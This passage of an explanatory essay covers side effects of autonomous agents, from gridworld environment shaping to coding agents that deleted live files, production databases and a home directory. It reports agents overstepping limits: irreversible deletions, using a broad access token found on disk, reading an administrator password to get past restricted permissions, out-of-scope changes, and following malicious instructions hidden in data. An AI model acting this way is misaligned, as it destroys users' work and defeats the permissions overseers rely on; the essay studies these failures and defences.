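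People can also give the agent the missing feature after deployment, but someone first has to discover that it is missing.

### How the person and the agent take turns

In environment shaping, the agent plans its task as usual and knows nothing about side effects. The person and the agent share a map of the environment and some examples of the agent's behaviour, so the person doesn't need to understand the agent's model. The person starts with a list of possible modifications, a slack for the agent's task and a limit on the harm they will tolerate. The method then works as follows:

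1. The agent plans its task and shares a few sample trajectories, because a complete policy can be too large to share.
2. The person works out the agent's policy π from these trajectories and estimates how much harm it does. If the harm is within the limit, they stop.
3. Otherwise, they choose the modification ω with the highest utility: U(ω) = N(π, E) − N(π, E_ω) − C(ω)
4. The agent replans in the modified environment and shares new trajectories. If it can't complete the task within its slack, the person undoes the modification.
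5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the harm is within the limit, they have tried every modification, or no remaining one is worth its cost.

N(π, E) is the harm that policy π does in environment E, E_ω is the environment after modification ω, and C(ω) is the cost of that modification in units of harm.

Suppose the rug covers only the two squares that Route A crosses. In the experiments, a sheet lowers utility by 0.2 per square and removing the rug lowers it by 0.4 per square. Either change prevents 10 units of harm, so the sheet has a utility of 9.6 and removal has a utility of 9.2. Blocking access to the rug would force the robot onto Route B, which a slack below 2 doesn't allow.

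A change to the environment can become worthwhile when the task is repeated, because people make the change once and it prevents harm on every run. If the change carries a one-time penalty of 30 units and prevents 10 units of harm per delivery, it isn't worthwhile for one delivery but is for four.

If the person knows the agent's exact policy, the modified environment never leads to more harm than the original, and the agent can always complete its task within the slack. The method can't guarantee that harm stays within the limit, since the list may contain no modification that is both effective and cheap enough.

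### Why a sheet works without a rug feature

A modification is policy-preserving if the agent behaves the same way before and after it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that a modification is policy-preserving whenever it changes only features that don't affect the agent's policy. The agent still faces the same planning problem, so if it always breaks ties in the same way, it finds the same solution.

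For a robot with no rug feature, covering the rug with a sheet meets this condition, provided the sheet doesn't change how the box slides. The robot still can't tell the rug from bare floor and still takes Route A in 6 pushes, but crossing the rug no longer does harm. A sheet also works if the rug covers the whole floor and no route would keep it clean.

The missing feature is even useful here, because the owner can be confident that the robot won't react to the change. A robot that recognised the sheet as an obstacle might take a different route.

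Moving the rug from Route A to Route B is also policy-preserving, but it is less reliable because, with a slack of 2, the robot may take Route B and dirty the rug. The researchers call a modification robust if the harm stays within the limit under every policy the slack allows. The sheet is robust because the box doesn't touch the rug on any route.

### Results in simulated rooms and roads

The box-pushing experiments used a 15×15 grid with a rug and a vase, with a penalty of 5 for damaging either one. The robot's state contained only its location and whether it was pushing the box. There were 24 possible modifications, including covering or removing the rug and moving the vase to a corner. The task slack and the harm limit were both zero.

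After at most five sample trajectories, the simulated person could choose a policy-preserving modification that prevented all harm. With five or more trajectories, a budget of three modifications halved the number the person had to evaluate, from two to one or from six to three. When two modifications lead to similar rooms, the algorithm discards the more expensive one to make better use of the budget.

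In the 2022 version by Saisubramanian and colleagues, feedback failed with the same limited state, but the robot also had zero slack, so it couldn't take even one extra step around the rug. Covering the rug with a sheet requires no slack.

In the driving experiments, a car could slow down for potholes or cross them quickly, with a penalty of 2 for shallow ones and 5 for deep ones. The person could fill potholes at a cost of 2 each or lower the speed limit at a cost of 0.5 per pothole in the area. The car had a slack of 25%. When the person could evaluate every modification, ten trajectories were enough to prevent all harm. With a budget of four modifications, shaping reduced harm but didn't eliminate it, even with more trajectories.

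Feedback failed here too, and the researchers blame the car's state, which contained only its location. But potholes don't move, so the car could in principle have identified them by location. How the car generalised from its feedback may have mattered as much as the missing feature.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also simulated between 10 and 300 cars on the same roads. Shaping substantially reduced the total harm. With 300 cars, shaping took about 752 seconds, or 491 with a budget. Feedback sometimes reduced harm as much when there were few cars, but someone had to oversee each car.

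The researchers suggest lowering the speed limit on a quiet road and filling the potholes on a busy one, but their utility formula alone doesn't lead to this choice. If both changes prevent all the harm, the lower limit always scores better because it is cheaper, however many cars use the road. The formula leaves out the time drivers lose, so only the slack can rule out a limit that delays them too much.

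### Whether users would make the changes

The experiments simulated the person, so they couldn't show whether real users would cooperate. To find out, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and screened them for fluency in English and familiarity with AI. They invited 300 people over the age of 30 to take a survey about a household robot and a self-driving car, and analysed 180 valid responses for each product.

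About 74% of respondents were willing to put down a protective sheet for the household robot. Of those, 64% (about 48% of all respondents) would pay $10 for the sheet if the manufacturer didn't provide one. For the car, 92.5% were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed, and 62% of those would pay $50 for it.

The sensor changes the car rather than the road, so the higher figure is weak evidence of people's willingness to alter their surroundings. Covering the rug with a sheet is a fairer test, but it is also one of the easiest changes to make. Somebody who would cover a rug might refuse to remove it or rearrange the furniture.

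About a third of respondents also said they might trust the household robot less if its side effects didn't decrease over time, and 43% said the same about the car.

### Finding out where a feature is missing

Somebody would have to cover the rug in every room where the box-pushing robot works, whereas extending the robot's state could protect all the rugs at once.

Conflicting feedback can reveal that the state is incomplete. For example, the car that can't detect ambulances receives both approval and objections in situations that it represents as the same state. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use such conflicts to predict an agent's blind spots.

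A majority vote would usually classify such a state as safe, because acceptable outcomes are more common. The researchers instead use an algorithm that alternates between estimating which states are blind spots and how reliable each kind of label is. For example, a demonstration that differs from the agent's choice is weaker evidence of a blind spot than a direct objection, because both actions may be acceptable.

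A random forest then generalises to states the agent hasn't visited. Blind spots are often rare, so the researchers give them extra weight in training. They then adjust the model so that the share of states it flags is about the same as the share of blind spots in the original data.

The agent's performance depends heavily on where the labels come from. In the game with the bird and the pipes, one agent learned from demonstrations and then from a lenient review of the actions it would have taken instead. It asked for help 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than the −316 it scored without ever asking. The reviewer had accepted its early deviations from the demonstrations, so the agent didn't ask for help and ended up flying too high. When an equally lenient reviewer corrected the agent as it flew, it asked 14% of the time and scored −125.

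A blind-spot model identifies when the agent should ask for help, but not which feature the agent lacks. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and Nushi (2019) use a person's demonstrations to identify features that the person relies on and the agent lacks. They then train blind-spot models and transfer control between the agent and the person to avoid dangerous errors.

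### Adding the feature

In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) let a robot extend its own state with features that its sensors supply but its planner doesn't yet use. Suppose a person approves half of the robot's requests to open a closed door and refuses the rest. The robot looks for an unused feature that explains the difference, and finds that the person always approves light doors and refuses heavy ones. It adds door size to its state if this improves its predictions of the person's answers enough on data set aside for testing.

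In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues tested a later version on a simulated delivery robot. At first, the robot considered only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered the visibility at crossings, the size of doors, whether they could be pushed open, and how many pedestrians were around. Over 200 deliveries, the robot added four features that accounted for all of these. It couldn't measure pedestrian traffic, so it used the time of day instead. Door colour didn't mislead it, even though colour matched door size exactly in one building.

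By the end, the robot chose the right level of human involvement in over 90% of the states it had visited. It needed less feedback over time, while a robot that couldn't add features kept needing it at the same rate. The researchers also tried the method on a physical robot, which learned to take a longer route that used only push doors.

Like the other methods that learn from feedback, this one depends on where the robot has been. In the 2020 experiments, a robot that always made the same delivery used only one crossing, so it never learned that visibility mattered.

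Rare harm is also hard to distinguish from human error. Basich and colleagues assume that people usually give the same answer in the same situation, and their simulated person answered at random 5% of the time. If only 2% of pushes go over a rug, the objections to dirtying it may look like mistakes. The blind-spot method treats a single objection as proof of a blind spot, so it would detect the problem with the rug, but it would also accept a mistaken objection as proof.

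Basich and colleagues prove that the robot eventually resolves every conflict if the person is consistent enough, the robot keeps encountering every situation, and its sensors supply every feature the person uses. If the box-pushing robot's camera already identifies surface types, the robot could add surface type to its state and learn a penalty for pushing the box over rugs. Adding surface type this way wouldn't be enough for a ban or a baseline penalty, because the method doesn't change the transition model.

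A robot can also add too many features. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a robot may already have the relevant feature, but that feature may work poorly in new surroundings. If the robot adds a new feature each time this happens, its state keeps growing and it may learn spurious correlations. The paper's method therefore distinguishes missing features from existing ones that work poorly. It asks the person to teach a missing feature, but trains an existing one on more varied data.

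In *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent proposes additions to its observations and a human designer decides whether to make them, though the experiments were small simulations without real designers. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies which of its existing features have received too little feedback and asks about those. This helps if the robot has a feature for rugs but can't estimate how much the owner cares about them.

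### What the person has to get right

Environment shaping shifts the need for an accurate description of harm from the agent to the person. Suppose the box also scratches the floor in a place the owner never looks. The owner's estimate of harm leaves out the scratches, so laying a mat to prevent them seems like effort with no benefit. In the experiments, the simulated person knew the exact penalty for every kind of damage, but real users may overlook some damage.

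The person must also predict what the agent will do. In the box-pushing experiments, each action had a 10% chance of making the robot slide to the right. If the box reaches a rug only after a slide that happens in one run out of ten, a person who examines five sample trajectories has a 59% chance of not seeing it happen. With 50 trajectories, that chance falls to 0.5%, but the person has ten times as many to examine.

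Even a person who understands the problem may be unable to fix it. A driver can't fill potholes on a public road, and some changes require special skills. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the person can make every modification on the list, and don't explain how to draw up the list. Evaluating many modifications also takes time, and the agent has to replan for each one. Policy-preserving modifications would avoid the replanning, but they are hard to identify in advance without knowing the agent's model.

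Changes that help with one task may hinder another. A sheet that protects the rug from boxes also keeps a robot vacuum from cleaning it, and a barrier around the rug could block a second robot's route. The researchers acknowledge that permanent modifications can introduce new side effects. Their method assumes that the agent repeats the same task, and in the experiments with up to 300 cars, the cars differed only in their starting points and destinations.

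## Language-model agents that act on computers

A large language model can learn that people mind losing their files from its training text, which contains many complaints about deleted photographs and broken databases. A coding agent built on such a model can therefore usually explain why it shouldn't delete somebody's work. The designer of the box-pushing robot had to supply that kind of knowledge by hand, as a penalty, a locked feature or a deviation measure.

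A language-model agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's requests. The model writes a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs it, usually with the user's privileges, and returns the output so the model can choose the next call. The agent's description of the machine is therefore the text it has read so far, which includes the user's request, the output of earlier commands and any files it has opened.

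An agent can know that deleting the only copy of a file is harmful without knowing which files on the machine it is using have no other copy. If two folders look the same in the text it has read, it can't tell them apart, just as the robot can't tell a rug from bare floor. Unlike the robot, which has no way to find the rug, the agent can often learn what it needs by running one more command.

### Links mistaken for copies

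In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The post, since deleted, is the only source for this account. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had told the agent to repair software by working on copies and leaving the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files.

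A second report, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, explains how the deletion happened. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script. That script's safeguard for linked folders didn't protect the folders nested below them. It removed 55,550 files instead of the 7,332 the agent expected. It also destroyed the stored contents and history in the project's Git repository, and the developer had no remote copy.

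The safeguard suggests that the agent knew links could be dangerous. Its mistake was about where this particular script would end up.

If the agent had faced a penalty of 1 for every live file it deleted, it would have predicted a penalty of 0, because every path in its script began inside the mirror. The actual penalty would have been 48,218. To predict the harm, the agent needed to work out where each path led. Asking for permission might not have helped either, because the developer would probably have said yes if asked whether the agent could delete the old mirror.

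The developer had already banned changes to the originals, and the agent broke the ban without realising it. The operating system could have enforced the ban, because Windows checks the permissions on the file itself, whichever path a program takes to reach it. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete anything in the live project, the script would have failed there, whatever the agent believed about the links. Setting those permissions requires knowing which files are live, and the developer knew that.

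A snapshot of the live project would have shown the loss afterwards and let the files be restored, provided it was stored somewhere the script couldn't reach, unlike the Git repository. To compare the result with a baseline before deleting anything, the agent would have had to predict the result, but a simple prediction might have been enough. If it had first listed the files its script would remove, it would have found more than seven times as many as it expected, even without knowing about junctions.

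### A powerful token and a reused variable

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent responsible was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine's summary of his account, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to solve it alone. It used an access token that was intended for a limited function but gave broad permissions on Railway, the company's cloud platform. With one call, it deleted the storage volume that held both the database and its backups. The agent later wrote that it had made assumptions without checking them.

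Railway's account supports the main points. Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that the platform treated the agent's request like one from any deployment script. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent lacked information about what this token allowed and what this volume contained, not the general knowledge that production databases matter. A similar gap caused a loss at DataTalks.Club in February 2026, which *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) recounts from the owner's report. A coding agent used Terraform, a tool that keeps a file describing which servers and databases exist. The file was out of date, and when the agent ran the command to destroy what the file listed, the command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff found another snapshot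 a day later.

Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory for a different reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He had asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files left by other agents. During a safety review of the script, Anthropic's harness switched to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which tested whether the script would recognise the home directory as dangerous to delete. The script passed, but the test's own cleanup step then deleted the home directory, because the code used the same variable name for the path it was testing and the path it was supposed to clean up. Guillemot recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources.

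The agent had the right path and had just identified the danger, so its description of the machine was good enough. Its error was in the transition model. It wrongly predicted what its own code would do, and a fuller description of the machine would not have corrected that. A penalty for deleting the home directory would have failed for the same reason, since the agent expected the cleanup to delete something else. A ban enforced by the operating system could have stopped the deletion, but an agent often needs to change files in its user's home directory, so a backup on another machine would have been simpler.

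Tom's Hardware suggests that the more capable model might have detected the reused name. That is plausible, but nobody reran the test to check.

### How often agents make unrequested changes

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 76 reports the cause was that the model pursued the wrong goal, in 50 that it went beyond the scope of the task, and in 27 that it used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the shell reads as the user's home directory, and deleted that directory instead.

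Agents also ignored instructions in 38 reports. In 28, they lost instructions when the harness shortened a long conversation to make room for more. Losing an instruction removes part of the agent's description of the task, whereas an agent that ignores an instruction still has it. A report can have more than one cause. The reports come from people who chose to publicise a problem, so they don't show how often such problems happen in ordinary use.

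Benchmarks give better evidence about the role of missing information. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the prompt contained the complete starting state of the user's email, calendar and tickets, so the models had every record they needed. They still made unauthorised changes, from 5.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was about 21–22% when records depended on one another or were spread across several tools, compared with 9–11% otherwise.

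Missing information can still explain some of these failures. If Alice has sent two emails with the same subject and the user asks to forward "Alice's email", nothing in the mailbox shows which one the user means. Models were instructed to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of runs they made a change first. Other failures are harder to explain this way. When asked to reply to a customer about an outage, some models also added an unrequested comment to a linked internal ticket.

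Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested the effect of stating the permitted scope. They built 500 scenarios and ran each with and without a passage in the prompt saying what the agent was allowed to do. On paired scenarios, removing that passage raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and a file named `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the file. The models had presumably learned that passwords matter, but the filename looked disposable.

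Agents may also fail to act on information that is available to them. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects and judged them by their commands and the resulting state. In 241 tasks, something in the project, such as a README file or a code comment, indicated that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe. Models acted harmfully in 82.5% of these runs, excluding runs where they were unable to do the task or refused unnecessarily. In another 186 tasks, where the request was harmless but the agent could take a risky shortcut, the rate was 68.3%. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, acted harmfully in 54.7% of its runs.

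Every task was designed around a hazard, so these rates don't apply to everyday work. The 82.5% includes both agents that missed the warning and agents that saw it and carried on. Better access to information would help only the first group.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 7,400 tasks that compares each software repository before and after an agent works on it. When the task was to write code, agents deleted files they had not been asked to delete in at most 0.5% of runs. When the task was to move or delete files, the rate for two open-source agents, OpenHands and smolagents, ranged from 8.0% to 24.0% depending on the model. The researchers conclude that most of the misbehaviour comes from poor control of tools rather than lack of knowledge. Giving agents specific guidelines and purpose-built tools reduced misbehaviour by 52% for smolagents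 and 32% for OpenHands.

On simple tasks, unrequested changes can be rare. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports how often agents made them on tasks that only required looking something up. An agent using a terminal made a change in 9 of 465 tasks, and one using ready-made tools in 2 of 466. According to the paper, side effects are likely to matter more on harder tasks.

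All these benchmarks need a rule for which changes count, just as a deviation measure does. Do and colleagues leave out cache files that programs create automatically. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares a database before and after each task but ignores fields such as the time of the last update. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can list every possible side effect before the task, so it checks the record of each run separately for unrequested actions, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart.

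### Penalties for language-model agents

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty for harm to people who weren't involved in a task. Two agents share a code repository, and each can edit only its own files. An agent that needs a change to the other's file is supposed to ask a reviewer, but when the reviewer is unavailable, the other agent can make the change as a favour. In the tasks that test the penalty, the obvious change breaks an absent team's software, although a safe alternative exists.

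The researchers also tried automatic reports of the damage. If something had broken, a basic report listed the files edited in the last round. A causal report identified the exact code responsible. Each condition had 200 tasks. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
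| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Basic damage report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Causal damage report | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but agents also helped each other less and completed fewer of the tasks that needed a favour. The causal report prevented almost as much harm, and favours became more common. It showed agents which edit in the repository had broken whose software, which they couldn't have known from general knowledge.

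Harm also depended on the model, even when the available information was the same. In the main experiments, which had no penalty or damage reports, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in at most 1.4% of its favours on such tasks, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did harm in 42.5% to 75.2%. Claude often found the safe alternative.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, the absent team's tests show when an edit has done damage. A penalty can also target actions that a simple rule can identify as bad. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses a rule based on the action and the state before it to flag steps such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. The researchers trained a small model on tasks in a real command-line environment. With a reward for success alone, the model committed 3.71 violations per episode. With the penalty as well, it committed 0.66. Its success rate was around 10% in both cases.

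In a separate experiment, training on the penalty alone, without the reward for success, reduced task success to zero every time, because an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. The robot stays still for the same reason when λ is too high.

Li and Shi recommend penalising only actions that a program can check. The penalty is then reliable for the actions on the list. But it would not have distinguished the good deletions from the bad ones in the September case, because the command to delete a folder of copies looks the same as the command to delete a folder of links. The rule would have to check where the links led or penalise both commands.

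Another approach, from *Small agents should know what their tools do*, is to tell the agent what kind of effect each tool has: computing something, reading data, making a change that someone can correct later, or doing something irreversible. Sending an email is irreversible because the recipient can't unread it. The agent should ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, and a program checks whether it did. Before training, a small model deleted something or sent a message without confirmation 94 times in the main test. Training on good examples raised the model's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar tasks and from 74% to 83% in an online shop it had never seen.

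The model only partly carried over its habit of asking first to the shop's tools, because it had associated the habit with particular tool names. Showing it the effect labels helped only a little. Training it to avoid bad actions, in addition to training it on good ones, did not help further. The labels also describe a tool in general, so a label can show that deletion is irreversible but not that the folder about to be deleted contains links to the originals.

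Overman and Bayati adapt an AUP-style penalty to language models. A set of overseers, such as smaller models, scores a proposed action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is based on how much the scores differ.

### Permissions and sandboxes

Most harnesses also restrict what agents can do. Some block commands that match forbidden patterns. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which such filters failed because they checked a command's text and not its effect. An agent that can't use the standard delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python. A permitted command can also have unexpected effects. The command to run a build script has the same text whether or not the script deletes source files, so a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two cases, which is a version of state aliasing.

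A sandbox limits which files a program can reach, so it doesn't need to recognise every harmful command. Like a ban, it also blocks harmless work. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that stopped agents from running tests or building software. The harness then prompted users to let the command run outside the sandbox, and repeated prompts led them to switch the protection off. Agents could still delete anything inside the sandbox. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had approved all actions automatically.

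Asking first seems to reduce unrequested changes. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands, which pauses to ask before continuing, acted outside its scope in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for three products with more permissive settings. The rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, so the harness made a large difference even though the model's general knowledge was the same.

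Kaya and colleagues tested database permissions by giving small open-weight models ordinary tasks with hidden hazards, such as cleaning up test data stored near production data. They ran 9,468 trials on nine database systems. On one of them, Valkey, every new connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. In 23 of the 57 trials that lost data there, a command meant to empty the staging database emptied the production database instead. The mistake was about which database the model was connected to, not what the command did.

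Restricted permissions on Valkey block that command. With these permissions, agents stopped destroying original production data, although the models were no better informed. The restrictions helped much less on PostgreSQL, MySQL, ClickHouse and OpenSearch, where the restricted accounts couldn't drop whole tables or their equivalents but could still delete individual records, which agents sometimes need to do. Between a third and just over half of the remaining losses came from agents following malicious instructions hidden in the data. These figures for original data come from an analysis that the researchers added after seeing their first results.

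An agent may also find a way around its permissions. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, agents read and used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in an application table, mostly after the database had refused a request. This was rare, but the PocketOS agent also found a token that its task didn't call for. Permissions offer little protection if an agent can find more powerful credentials.

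Choudhury and colleagues tested bans written as instructions. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped them from asking each other directly, but the agents that owned the files still volunteered favours, and 44.4% of those did harm, almost the same share as before. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required eliminated favours, but the agents that needed a change could not finish, even when a safe change existed.

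A ban can also depend on who is acting. According to Railway's documentation, its command for deleting files from a volume won't run when an AI agent calls it, so a human has to run it. This removes the need to judge which of an agent's deletions are safe, but it also blocks the safe ones.

### Snapshots and undo

A snapshot is a baseline that someone can restore. The gridworld penalties depended on predicting how an action would change the world, but with a snapshot the agent can act first and then compare the result with the earlier state. This avoids some errors in the transition model, provided the snapshot is complete and the change is still reversible.

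Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the original files unchanged until the user accepts the changes. After each command, it shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can make the changes permanent.

The tests of YoloFS used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in ten of the 11 tasks, and in the other it inspected the program and asked the user. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for destructive changes.

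The model that had let a formatter delete documents recognised the problem when it saw a list of the deleted files, which the robot without a rug feature couldn't have done. This is the best evidence that general knowledge can be useful once an agent has accurate information about the machine.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. Another script replaced the user's settings with default ones, which the agent judged to be expected when installing software. The list of changes was accurate, but the agent also needed to know what the user wanted to keep. With YoloFS, a user who read the list carefully could still reject the changes.

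A system like this could have helped in the September case and in Guillemot's. It would have shown that the cleanup script was deleting 48,218 files outside the mirror, and held the deletion of the home directory for review. YoloFS runs only on Linux, so the first case would have needed a Windows equivalent. YoloFS couldn't have undone the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, because those happened on cloud providers' servers, where only the providers could offer an undo. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, and it extended this to the programming interface the agent had used (Railway, 2026).

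Kaya and colleagues found that automatic snapshots greatly reduced permanent data loss in databases. With default settings, agents caused permanent loss of protected records in none of the 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because MySQL normally keeps a log that can help to rebuild lost data, but the experiment loaded the data with logging off. Across all the systems, the agent had deleted only a spare copy of a table in more than half of the trials with a loss. The researchers also tried to recover the data within seconds, while a real user might not notice the loss for days.

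A snapshot is useful only if the agent's mistake can't destroy it too. The developer in the September case kept the Git history inside the project, PocketOS had its backups on the same volume as its database, and the command at DataTalks.Club deleted the automated snapshots. Git also doesn't record files outside the repository or files that the user has told it to ignore. Zhong and colleagues note that the ignored files are often the sensitive ones. A Git baseline can therefore leave out things the agent might damage, just as a state with no feature for the rug leaves out the rug.

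Restoring a snapshot can also undo other people's work. If an agent damages a shared project at noon and somebody restores the whole disk from that morning's snapshot, everything colleagues saved in between is lost. YoloFS avoids the problem by keeping the agent's changes separate from everyone else's. The starting-state baseline also fails to separate them, because it counts any difference from the starting state as a side effect, including changes other people made.

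Some effects can't be undone. Leaks of passwords and other secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues counted, and restoring a file doesn't make its leaked contents secret again. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before an agent reads a file that no rule covers. The prompt shows the file's real path instead of the command, but the user still has to know what the file contains.
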